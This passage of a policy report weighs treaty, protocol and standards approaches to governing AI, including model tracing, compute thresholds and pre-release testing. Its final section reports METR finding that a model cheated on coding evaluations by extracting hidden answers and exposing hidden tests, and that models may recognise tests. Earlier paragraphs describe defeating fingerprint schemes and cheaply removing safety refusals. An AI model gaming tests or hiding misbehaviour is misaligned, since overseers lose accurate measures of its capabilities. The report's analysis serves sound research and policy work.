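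Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument in May that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes belonged to states and had identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Like AI companies, banks compete across borders, and no bank can contain a systemic risk alone. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, prefers standards for another reason, which is that controlling chips becomes less useful as open-weight models spread and developers learn to run models more efficiently. This problem also affects Trager's scheme, at least in part, because the scheme relies on chip exports for pressure and on data from computing providers for monitoring.

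The precedents are less favourable than they look. Of those Trager cites, only the FATF shows that a body can do without a treaty, because states founded the organisations for civil aviation and shipping by treaty. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) points out that countries apply the FATF's standards with varying effectiveness. Launderers can therefore look for the weakest jurisdiction.

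The same gap between law and compliance could arise in AI. Trager is right that anyone can check without inspections whether the United States has a law on reporting AI incidents, but checking whether a company obeys it is much harder. The organisation he proposes would rely on data from computing providers and on information-sharing agreements with developers, so it would learn less than an inspector with access to the model weights.

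### Smaller groups of states

A standards body can begin with whichever countries are willing. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to act together. These countries would open their markets only to companies that accept safety tests before release and independent audits. They could also share laboratories and a common system for reporting incidents. None of them could put much pressure on a leading AI company alone, but a company would be reluctant to lose access to their combined market.

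However, a government that shuts out the best models also deprives its own hospitals and businesses of them. The threat is therefore more credible if the required tests are cheap and the group can use other models.

The smallest possible group is the United States and China. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts from both countries compare test methods and ways of reducing risks in cybersecurity, biology and nuclear security, without binding commitments. If the exchange worked, it could grow into a wider network of national regulators. The proposal is attractive because neither government would have to do much, but neither would have a remedy if the other ignored a danger.

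Small groups do not have to form a single system. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected overlapping institutions for particular uses of AI, because the problems and actors seemed too varied for one global body.

The best objection from supporters of a framework convention is that some countries are left out of writing the rules. Ramos cites the Global Partnership on AI, which now has 46 member countries. Membership is supposedly open, but a country that joins has to endorse principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, even if it had no say in drafting them. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, likewise argues that a framework for AI will be legitimate only if leading AI countries, middle powers and developing economies all have a voice.

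Some plans for standards would make the imbalance explicit. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes a body with peer review like the FATF's, in which a state's voting share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts. States without any would get one vote.

Excluded countries might also turn to another organisation, such as WAICO, which China proposed and which already brings together 38 countries by Ramos's count. If WAICO began to certify countries too, a company could choose the easier certificate, and the rival blocs that Villalobos and Maas fear would form. Two systems that each refuse trade might well do more damage than two treaties with different rules.

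Supporters of standards can reply that universal membership has not achieved much either. All 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Ramos, who oversaw the drafting, says they have applied it unevenly. The FATF began with 16 members and now has influence almost everywhere, because ignoring it is expensive. Trager also presents his organisation as a foundation for further measures, so a later treaty could adopt standards that governments had already tried.

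This answer is fair on effectiveness but only partial on legitimacy. A country that adopts a rule because it would otherwise lose access to chips has had little say in it. A standards body could reduce the problem by giving such countries seats early, though each new seat would probably slow its decisions.

### The four positions side by side

| Position | What it regulates | Speed | Membership | Enforcement |
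|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convention with protocols | General aims and institutions first, then the subject of each protocol | The convention may come early, but every protocol needs its own negotiation and ratification | As many states as possible | Review by the Conference of the Parties, and verification if the parties agree to it |
| Biosafety-style protocol | The release of a model to users in a receiving state | Probably years, since Cartagena took almost eight from mandate to entry into force | Producing and receiving states | Each receiving state refuses a model or sets conditions |
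| Single detailed treaty | Training above a compute threshold | Limits apply at entry into force, but mean little until the main producing states ratify | A few producing states at first, above all the United States and China | Audits, inspections and orders to pause |
| Standards without a treaty | National laws on AI developers | Months to create the body, in Trager's estimate | Willing states, which may be a small group | Certification, public lists and refusal to trade |

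The single treaty and the standards body would both impose tests on developers before release, and the tests could be nearly the same. The two approaches differ mainly in what happens when a government changes its mind. Finke's treaty would require it to give four months' notice and explain the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw, whereas under Trager's scheme it could repeal its law the next day, and the other members could respond only by cutting off trade.

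## Can a general-purpose model be identified and traced?

Each of the four approaches needs a rule for which models it covers. A biosafety-style protocol depends on that rule the most, because a state that refuses a model has to recognise it if it turns up later under another name or inside hospital software. Inspectors can usually do this for modified maize. For AI models, they have a fair chance if the original developer helps them, and a much poorer one if somebody has altered a published model to hide its origin.

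### Why inspectors can trace modified maize

When a company inserts a gene into maize, the new DNA lands at one place in the plant's genome. The junction between the inserted DNA and the plant's own DNA is in practice unique to that insertion, and any descendant that inherits the gene normally inherits the junction too. The plant's identifier refers to this insertion, so different varieties that carry it share the same identifier.

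A laboratory can look for the junction with a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. European Union law requires a company seeking approval for a modified food crop to supply a detection method and samples, so official laboratories do not have to work out the junction themselves. The Cartagena parties treat detection separately from risk assessment, and the Convention on Biological Diversity lists a decision on each among the results of their tenth meeting.

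In 2006, traces of LLRICE601, an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice from Bayer CropScience, turned up in American commercial rice before any regulator had approved it for sale. Laboratories could identify the rice and its developer by using PCR to test for the inserted DNA. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay growers up to $750 million. However, PCR testing could not show how the rice had entered the food supply, and the US Department of Agriculture never established this.

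### What remains after someone alters a model

A model's closest equivalent to a plant identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from its file of weights. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash completely. An inspector with access to a company's servers could use the hash to check that the company runs the version a government approved. But a hash identifies only one exact file, so it doesn't cover modified versions of the model the way the maize identifier covers a plant's descendants.

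| What happens to the model | What an inspector can still use |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the published weights unchanged | The hash, if the inspector can get the file |
| The company updates the model under the same product name | The company's records of its versions |
| A developer trains it further | Similarities in the weights and the answers |
| A developer merges it with a related model | Similarities to both parents, though the treaty must say which one counts |
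| A developer compresses it or removes some of its parts | Similarities in the weights that remain |
| A developer trains a different model on its answers | Perhaps some habits of style or reasoning, but no inherited weights |
| A firm builds it into a product or an agent | The answers, mixed with the effects of the firm's instructions and tools |

A product name does not reliably identify a version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The name stayed the same throughout, so a government that had approved "GPT-4o" would have approved both versions unless its decision also gave a date or a hash.

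Companies that host another developer's model can change it without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services that claimed to run four of Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the original weights, using a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same model. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of the original weights. A difference need not be dangerous, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money, but a buyer could not have learned about it from the label. With about ten answers per question, the test caught a typical alteration only 77 percent of the time.

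Tracing is hardest when a model has been trained on another model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models published by Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead. An inspector who examined the better model's weights would trace it to Alibaba, although much of its skill at mathematics came from DeepSeek.

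DeepSeek announced what it had done, so nobody needed a test to detect it. But a developer who broke another company's terms of use, or who wanted to avoid a treaty, would have good reason to keep quiet.

### How accurate are fingerprinting tests?

Researchers have developed several ways to detect a model's ancestry, and the best results come from comparing weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two models began training from separate random starting points. A neural network's internal units can be reordered without changing its answers, so if two models are unrelated, the order of one model's units should bear no relation to the order of the other's. The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one model and measures again after each shuffle. With 99 shuffles, there is a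 one in a hundred chance that two unrelated models would be more similar in their original order than after every shuffle.

The researchers applied the method to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers designed another test that first matches up the units by their activity. They used it to identify which parts of a larger Llama 3.1 model Meta had kept when cutting it down to make a smaller one. Unlike the first test, this one doesn't give an exact error rate, although it behaved well in their experiments.

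An inspector often cannot get a model's weights and has to work from its answers alone. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that puts the same questions to a suspected derivative and its possible parent, then checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated models. In trials with more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the models the test flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives present. The largest models had about four billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models that a protocol would probably cover.

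Those figures would also look worse in an ordinary inspection, where most models are unrelated to the one the inspector wants. If a website hosted 100,000 models and 1,000 of them came from the banned model, a test that finds 85 percent of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce 850 correct matches and 990 false ones. A regulator could use that list to decide where to look next, but could hardly order the removal of every model on it.

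The original developer can help trace a model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues rely on the tendency of language models to memorise text seen late in training better than text seen earlier. If a developer shuffled the training data at random and recorded the order, a suspect model that has memorised the later passages better probably descends from that training run. The researchers tested more than 40 further-trained versions of open models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing so strong a pattern in an unrelated model was at most about one in a hundred million. A treaty could require developers to keep this record and show it to inspectors, much as the European Union requires seed companies to supply a detection method.

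Inspectors may also be able to identify a model inside a finished product. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) describes a method that told 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy using as few as eight carefully chosen questions, even when an application added its own instructions. The method works for versions that an inspector has already catalogued. An agent that uses different models for different steps would be harder to classify.

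Most of these experiments involve developers who were not trying to escape detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes for marking a model against deliberate evasion. In some of these schemes, the developer trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. The researchers designed attacks for the weaknesses of each scheme and defeated all ten, while leaving the model useful to ordinary users. Such marks would probably help honest firms keep track of the models they use, but a treaty could not rely on them against someone who had trained a model to help with fraud and wanted to conceal its source.

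### What else could a protocol name?

If the model itself is hard to identify, drafters could attach duties to something else. The weights are the most exact choice, since comparing their hashes shows whether two files are identical. But a developer could avoid a rule about one set of weights by changing them with a few more minutes of training.

The developer is a more stable target than the model, because a company keeps its address, accounts and staff when it replaces one model with another. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly takes this approach. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a rule would cover most of the models that people in a receiving state use today, because a few large companies supply them. It would miss an anonymous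 person who alters an open-weight model, and a small laboratory that achieves similar results with less money.

A rule based on capability would address the danger most directly. It could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, whoever built the model and however they trained it. Nobody would have to trace a derivative to its parent, because the rule would cover any derivative that had the capability itself. But someone must first test for the capability, and the result may depend on how hard the testers try to elicit it.

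Drafters could also regulate uses, such as medical advice or decisions about loans. A health authority in Ghana can find the country's clinics and ask which software they use. This approach suits harms that arise in a known setting, but a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent messages will not register that use.

The training run remains, and it has become the usual choice because a developer can estimate its size in advance.

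### What a compute threshold catches

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users.

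The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative rule for who is responsible when another company modifies a general-purpose model. The company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, and the original poses a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. At the time, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

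Lapwing, the hypothetical model from the biosafety-style protocol, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A modification that uses 1 percent of that compute falls far below the threshold.

| Training | Computation in FLOP | Position under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| The original Lapwing | 4 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose a systemic risk |
| The level at which a modifier becomes a provider | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ | One third of the original |
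| A modification with 1 percent of the original computation | 4 × 10²³ | About one thirty-third of that level, so the modifier does not become a provider |
| A new text model trained from scratch with the same 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ | Probably a general-purpose model, because the indicative line for those is 10²³ |

Under the last two rows, a company that uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new and fairly weak model probably has to document it as a general-purpose model. Oddly, a company that uses the same amount to change Lapwing, which is far more capable, probably does not. Thirty different companies could each make such a change without any of them becoming a provider.

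One percent is also a lot of computation. If a modern training chip completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them would need between eleven and twelve days to do that much. A developer can do considerable damage with much less. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million fragments takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a six-millionth of the computation used in Lapwing's original training. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes how Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

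The Commission's rule therefore makes sense as a way to avoid burdening every small firm that adapts a model for its customers, but it would be a bad way to find dangerous derivatives. A protocol could add a separate rule for any modification that removes safeguards, whatever its size, but inspectors would again have to test what a model does.

Better algorithms weaken the threshold further. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could match it with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much. The estimate is uncertain. The paper gives a range of five to fourteen months for the halving time, so the computation needed could fall by a factor of about three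 to twenty-eight over two years. Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up, as Miotti expected, but it would then cover more and more ordinary companies.

A developer can also use extra computation when people use the model instead of during training. The model may work through a problem at length, or produce many answers and keep the best one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model given extra computation could outperform one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already sometimes solved. This extra computation does not count towards a training threshold, so two copies of the same model may differ considerably in capability, depending on how much computation their users pay for.

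In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Defenders of thresholds do not generally claim that computation measures danger. The filter seems right for new models from large companies, but a protocol that defined the models it covers by computation alone would leave out most derivative models.

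### Genetic data and the Cali Fund

Biodiversity negotiators have already dealt with valuable information that people can use without the physical material it came from. The Nagoya Protocol, another protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, took effect in 2014. It requires a company to get permission before collecting genetic material in another country and to agree on how to share the benefits. It does not clearly cover digital sequence information (DSI), which is genetic data that researchers store in databases.

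Suppose a scientist collects a plant in Peru, sequences its DNA and uploads the result, and a drug company in Switzerland downloads the sequence without ever handling the plant. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) explains that the link to benefit-sharing can disappear unless the original agreement covered the data or the database recorded where the plant came from. The three main linked databases record 34 million downloads a year, and only 16 percent of their sequences include a country of origin.

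Governments took up the problem in 2016. By 2024 they had largely given up on tracing each genetic sequence to its users, and at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, they agreed on a common fund. The Cali Fund asks large companies in sectors that rely on genetic data, such as pharmaceuticals and plant breeding, to pay a share of their income regardless of which sequences they used. The suggested rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. According to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026), a company qualifies if its three-year average exceeds at least two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company with sales of $100 million and a profit of $8 million would pay $80,000 at the profit rate or $100,000 at the revenue rate.

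The payments are voluntary, and hardly anyone has paid. The fund started in 2025 with a target of $1 billion a year, according to Diario Libre's *COP17 acuerda textos clave para proteger la naturaleza* (2026). By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, including $1,000 from the British firm TierraViva AI. Asianet Newsable cites a London School of Economics study that found 21,690 possible contributors in 100 countries and estimated that they would contribute $3.65 billion a year if all paid the suggested rates. A more cautious estimate, which allows for uneven participation, was $929 million.

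Bob Kreiken, a technical adviser to the Dutch delegation, says in *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)* that the shortfall arose because companies do not have to pay and are waiting for more legal certainty, and because the rates are out of proportion to some sectors' use of the data. Companies want a certificate that their payment covers the sequences they use. But someone would again have to say which uses the certificate covers, and a company may have obtained the same data by many routes.

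Countries did not finish the fund's rules at the October 2026 meetings in Yerevan. They approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), but the decision on genetic data postponed most of the difficult points to the next conference in 2028. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, a Swedish account, confirms that governments kept the suggested rates. Kreiken adds that the fund's steering committee may issue certificates in the meantime and, with some reservations, distribute money. Governments also agreed on criteria for reviewing the system.

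The president's draft of that decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, left much undecided. It proposed a working group to develop the system before 2028 and invited governments to explain what they understood by "direct and indirect use" of genetic data. It would have allowed early payments to countries only once the fund held $150 million, about 14,000 times what it had collected. The African Group wanted governments to take a stronger role so that companies would not decide alone whether to pay, while Russia described contributions as voluntary.

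A model trained on another model's answers, like a drug developed from a downloaded sequence, is hard to trace to its source. To share benefits, an AI protocol could copy the fund's method and charge large AI companies by size, without tracing whose data or answers went into each model. The payments would have to be compulsory to raise much money. This method does not work for safety, because a government has to identify a dangerous model before it can refuse it.

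### Genome editing and the definition of an LMO

Genome editing has made the Cartagena Protocol's definition of a living modified organism unclear, because it requires a "novel combination of genetic material". A breeder who moves a bacterial gene into maize clearly creates one. A scientist who edits a genome may only cut the plant's own DNA at a chosen point and let the cell repair it, which can delete or change a few letters. The finished plant may contain no foreign DNA, and the same change could have arisen by chance.

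Some governments conclude that such a plant has no novel combination and so is not an LMO. Argentina has signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Since 2015 it has decided case by case, using wording close to the Protocol's definition, and it generally treats edited plants without foreign genes as conventional. Other governments look at the laboratory technique. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2018 that organisms made with new methods of inducing mutations fall under the EU's law on genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of those rules. The same plant could need a full assessment in one country and none in another, or its status in one country could change within a few years.

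A laboratory test cannot resolve the disagreement. PCR can detect an edit if the laboratory knows what to look for, but it usually cannot prove that the change came from a scientist rather than a natural mutation.

Seed companies dislike these differences between national rules. The International Seed Federation's *A Call for Policy Actions to Foster Plant Breeding Innovation* (2024) criticises inconsistent data requirements and the need to request several rulings on very similar edited products. Rules seem to be getting lighter. ISAAA's *Plant Innovation Updates* (2026), from an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, says governments around the world are working to streamline oversight of newer breeding techniques. National rules may therefore become more alike even if the Protocol's parties never agree on what its definition means.

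Besides their decision on risk assessment, governments in Yerevan adopted one on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). That summary mentions no common ruling on edited organisms. An advisory body had sent the meeting a draft on risk assessment, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, that proposed at most two new sets of voluntary guidance. Its bracketed list of possible topics included organisms that carry genome-editing machinery in their own cells. Drafters could list that topic without deciding whether a plant with a simple edit and no such machinery is an LMO.

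Even this modest step was controversial. Lim (2025), writing for the campaign group Third World Network in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, reports that a small minority of parties blocked progress on further guidance at the advisory body's October 2025 meeting.

A compute threshold in an AI protocol could lead to years of argument, as gene-edited plants have, over whether to count training on another model's answers or longer reasoning at the time of use. A state with a large AI industry would probably prefer the narrower reading.

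### Who is the operator of a derivative model?

Identification matters most when something has gone wrong. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress, adopted in 2010 and in force since March 2018, sets out who must respond when a living modified organism damages biodiversity. The damage must be significant, and it must be measurable or observable against a scientific baseline that accounts for natural variation. There must also be a causal link between the damage and the organism, which each state establishes under its own law.

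If those conditions hold, the state's authority identifies the operator that caused the damage. The operator must inform the authority, evaluate the damage and take reasonable measures to contain it or restore what was lost. If the operator fails to act, the authority may do the work itself and recover the cost. Ordinary claims for compensation stay largely with national courts.

The supplementary protocol defines an operator as any person in direct or indirect control of the organism. Depending on national law, this can include the developer, producer, exporter, importer, carrier or supplier, or the person who put the organism on the market. The list is long because many parties handle modified seed, and negotiators could not agree that one of them should always pay.

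If Lapwing's company publishes the weights, somebody in a third country could train the model to stop refusing requests and upload the result under a new name. A software firm in Accra could then build that version into a program for clinics, and the program could recommend a dangerous dose of a common drug.

The original company developed the model but lost control of the copies when it published them, and it can point out that its own version would have refused or answered correctly. The person who retrained the model made the harmful change and may be untraceable. The website that hosted the file could count as a supplier. The firm in Accra had direct control of the product, sold it and has an office that a Ghanaian official can visit, so the authority would most likely pursue it.

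Holding local firms responsible for the models they use gives them a reason to choose models with a clear origin and to test them. But it also places the cost on a small company in the receiving state, while the companies that earned the most from the technology may owe nothing. A protocol could change this by making the original developer share responsibility for foreseeable alterations. Developers who publish weights would object that they can't supervise strangers, and some would probably stop publishing.

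Causation would be at least as difficult to prove. Ghana would have to show that the program's advice caused the injury, that the advice came from the altered model, and, to hold the original company responsible, that the altered model descended from Lapwing. Comparing the weights could establish the last point if the firm still had the file. The company could still reply that several other models give the same wrong answer. An authority that finds unusual DNA in a rice shipment has physical evidence of which organism is there. A conversation with a model leaves no evidence unless someone logs it, and many people run open-weight models without keeping logs.

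### What would settle the question

An independent laboratory could run a blind trial to test whether tracing is reliable enough for a treaty. Developers would supply several thousand large models with known histories, including some that other teams had retrained, merged, compressed or deliberately disguised. The set would also need many unrelated models to measure false matches under realistic conditions. Inspectors would try to trace each model's origin, first with access to its weights and then using only its answers. A false match rate of one in ten thousand might be low enough to justify banning a product based on a match, but one in a hundred would be too high.

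The trial should treat models trained on another model's answers as a separate group. If inspectors could reliably link these models to their source, a protocol might cover derivatives in general. Otherwise, drafters would have to decide whether such a model is dangerous enough to need its own assessment, regardless of which model produced its training data.

Governments could also find out where the harm comes from by recording, for each serious incident, whether the model was a company's own service, an unaltered open-weight copy or an altered one. If nearly all serious harm involved services run by known companies, a protocol that identified models by developer and version would cover most cases, and the failures of fingerprinting would matter less. If anonymous derivatives caused a large share of the harm, a list of approved models would not help a receiving state much. That state would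 do better to control particular uses or persuade producing states to act before anyone publishes the weights.

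## Can the risks of a general-purpose model be assessed before release?

A government that has identified a model still has to judge whether to accept it. Biosafety assessors judge one organism for one use in one environment, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and when its developer applies for permission, most of its future users have not yet decided what to do with it. Testers can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but they have much weaker evidence on how likely it is to cause harm in a particular country. An assessment modelled on the Cartagena Protocol would need both kinds of evidence.

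### How developers test models now

Most assessment takes place inside the company that built the model. Its staff work out how someone might misuse the model or how it might malfunction, then run dangerous-capability tests on the abilities that matter in those scenarios. A test might be a set of virology questions, a simulated computer network to break into or a long programming task. People also try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. Red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing, but their results vary with their skill, their instructions and the tools the model can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

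The company compares the results with thresholds it has set for itself. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards or tighter access before release. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. The tests do influence decisions. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

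Companies usually publish a system card with a new model to describe the tests, results and safeguards. Some frameworks also refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments for a model's safety. A treaty with audits might require them. A safety case for a model with dangerous biological knowledge might claim that the model refuses harmful requests, that a separate filter blocks any harmful answers it still gives, and that staff ban users who keep trying. An outsider can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a list of scores.

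Outside evaluators check some of this work. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR cautions readers against treating its evaluation as formal oversight.

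### What the EU code adds

Companies can follow the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act for models with systemic risk. A company that signs must identify the risks, write scenarios for each one, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

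For the most serious risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin, partly because testers may not have found everything the model can do. It must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, which gives regulators some time to prepare.

A company gives the EU's AI Office a report by the time its model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company has supplied an interim report. The full report must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Independent evaluators must normally take part,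 unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

These duties are demanding, but the company both sets the tiers and judges whether its model is safe enough. Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate such a judgement before release. By contrast, the importing state makes the final decision on modified seed.

### Which steps of Annex III have a counterpart?

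Most elements of the method in Annex III of the Cartagena Protocol have some equivalent in the way companies assess AI models.

| Element of Annex III | Nearest equivalent for an AI model | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Identify new characteristics that could cause harm | Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming | Fairly well, for abilities that testers think to look for |
| Compare with the unmodified parent | Marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing models and other technologies | Partly, because the baseline rises with every release |
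| Evaluate likelihood from the exposure of the receiving environment | Scenarios and probability estimates | Poorly, because nobody knows who will use the model or for what |
| Evaluate the consequences | Severity estimates for each scenario | Partly |
| Estimate the overall risk | A score, a matrix or a probability distribution | In form, though the numbers rest largely on judgement |
| Recommend whether the risk is acceptable | The company's own tiers | Poorly, because the receiving state has no part in the decision |
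| Deal with remaining uncertainty | Safety margins, limited access and monitoring | Fairly well while the company runs the model on its own servers |
| Describe the receiving environment | No standard equivalent | Hardly at all |

The most serious gap is in estimating likelihood. An assessor of modified maize can estimate how far the pollen travels and how many hectares farmers will sow. An assessor of an AI model would need to estimate how many people will attempt something harmful, and what skills and equipment they will have.

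Suppose one in twenty people who attempt a dangerous task succeed without AI, and a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. If ten people try in a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If a thousand people try, it rises from 50 to 70. Careful testing could establish the multiplier of 1.4, but an assessor still would not know whether ten people or a thousand will try, and the risk differs a hundredfold between the two.

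The multiplier also depends on the user. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that a person working alone may gain information but still struggle with the laboratory work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory may be able to bypass checks that would stop the other two. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for each type of user. This would improve the estimate for each type, but an assessor would still have to guess how many users of that type mean harm.

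A biosafety assessor examines the receiving environment, including its geography, climate and wildlife. To assess a general-purpose model, Ghana's authority would have to consider which languages patients use, whether banks confirm large transfers by telephone and whether laboratories check who is ordering DNA. Ghanaian officials probably know these things better than a foreign company does. But the relevant facts change with each use of the model, and Bengio and colleagues say that when firms in many sectors build on one model, the range of applications makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. The EU code covers models rather than finished products, although companies should consider the software that others can reasonably be expected to build them into.

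### How far can the tests be trusted?

Even a model's capabilities can be hard to measure. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

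GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. METR's estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
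|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same for all three. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

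METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a receiving state that relied on it would depend partly on the applicant's own figures and partly on the assumption that a new model resembles earlier ones. The state would want an assessment to test that assumption.

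A model that misbehaves less in tests is not necessarily safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. To distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual tests before release do not provide. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently than they would in real use.

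Tests can also mislead when the model performs as well as it can. Chan and colleagues note that the leading model correctly answered 43.8 percent of one set of specialised questions about virology experiments, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering in their own areas of expertise. This result could lead people to overestimate how well a beginner using such a model would do in a laboratory.

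Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this expectation in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 77 people randomly assigned to one group could use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

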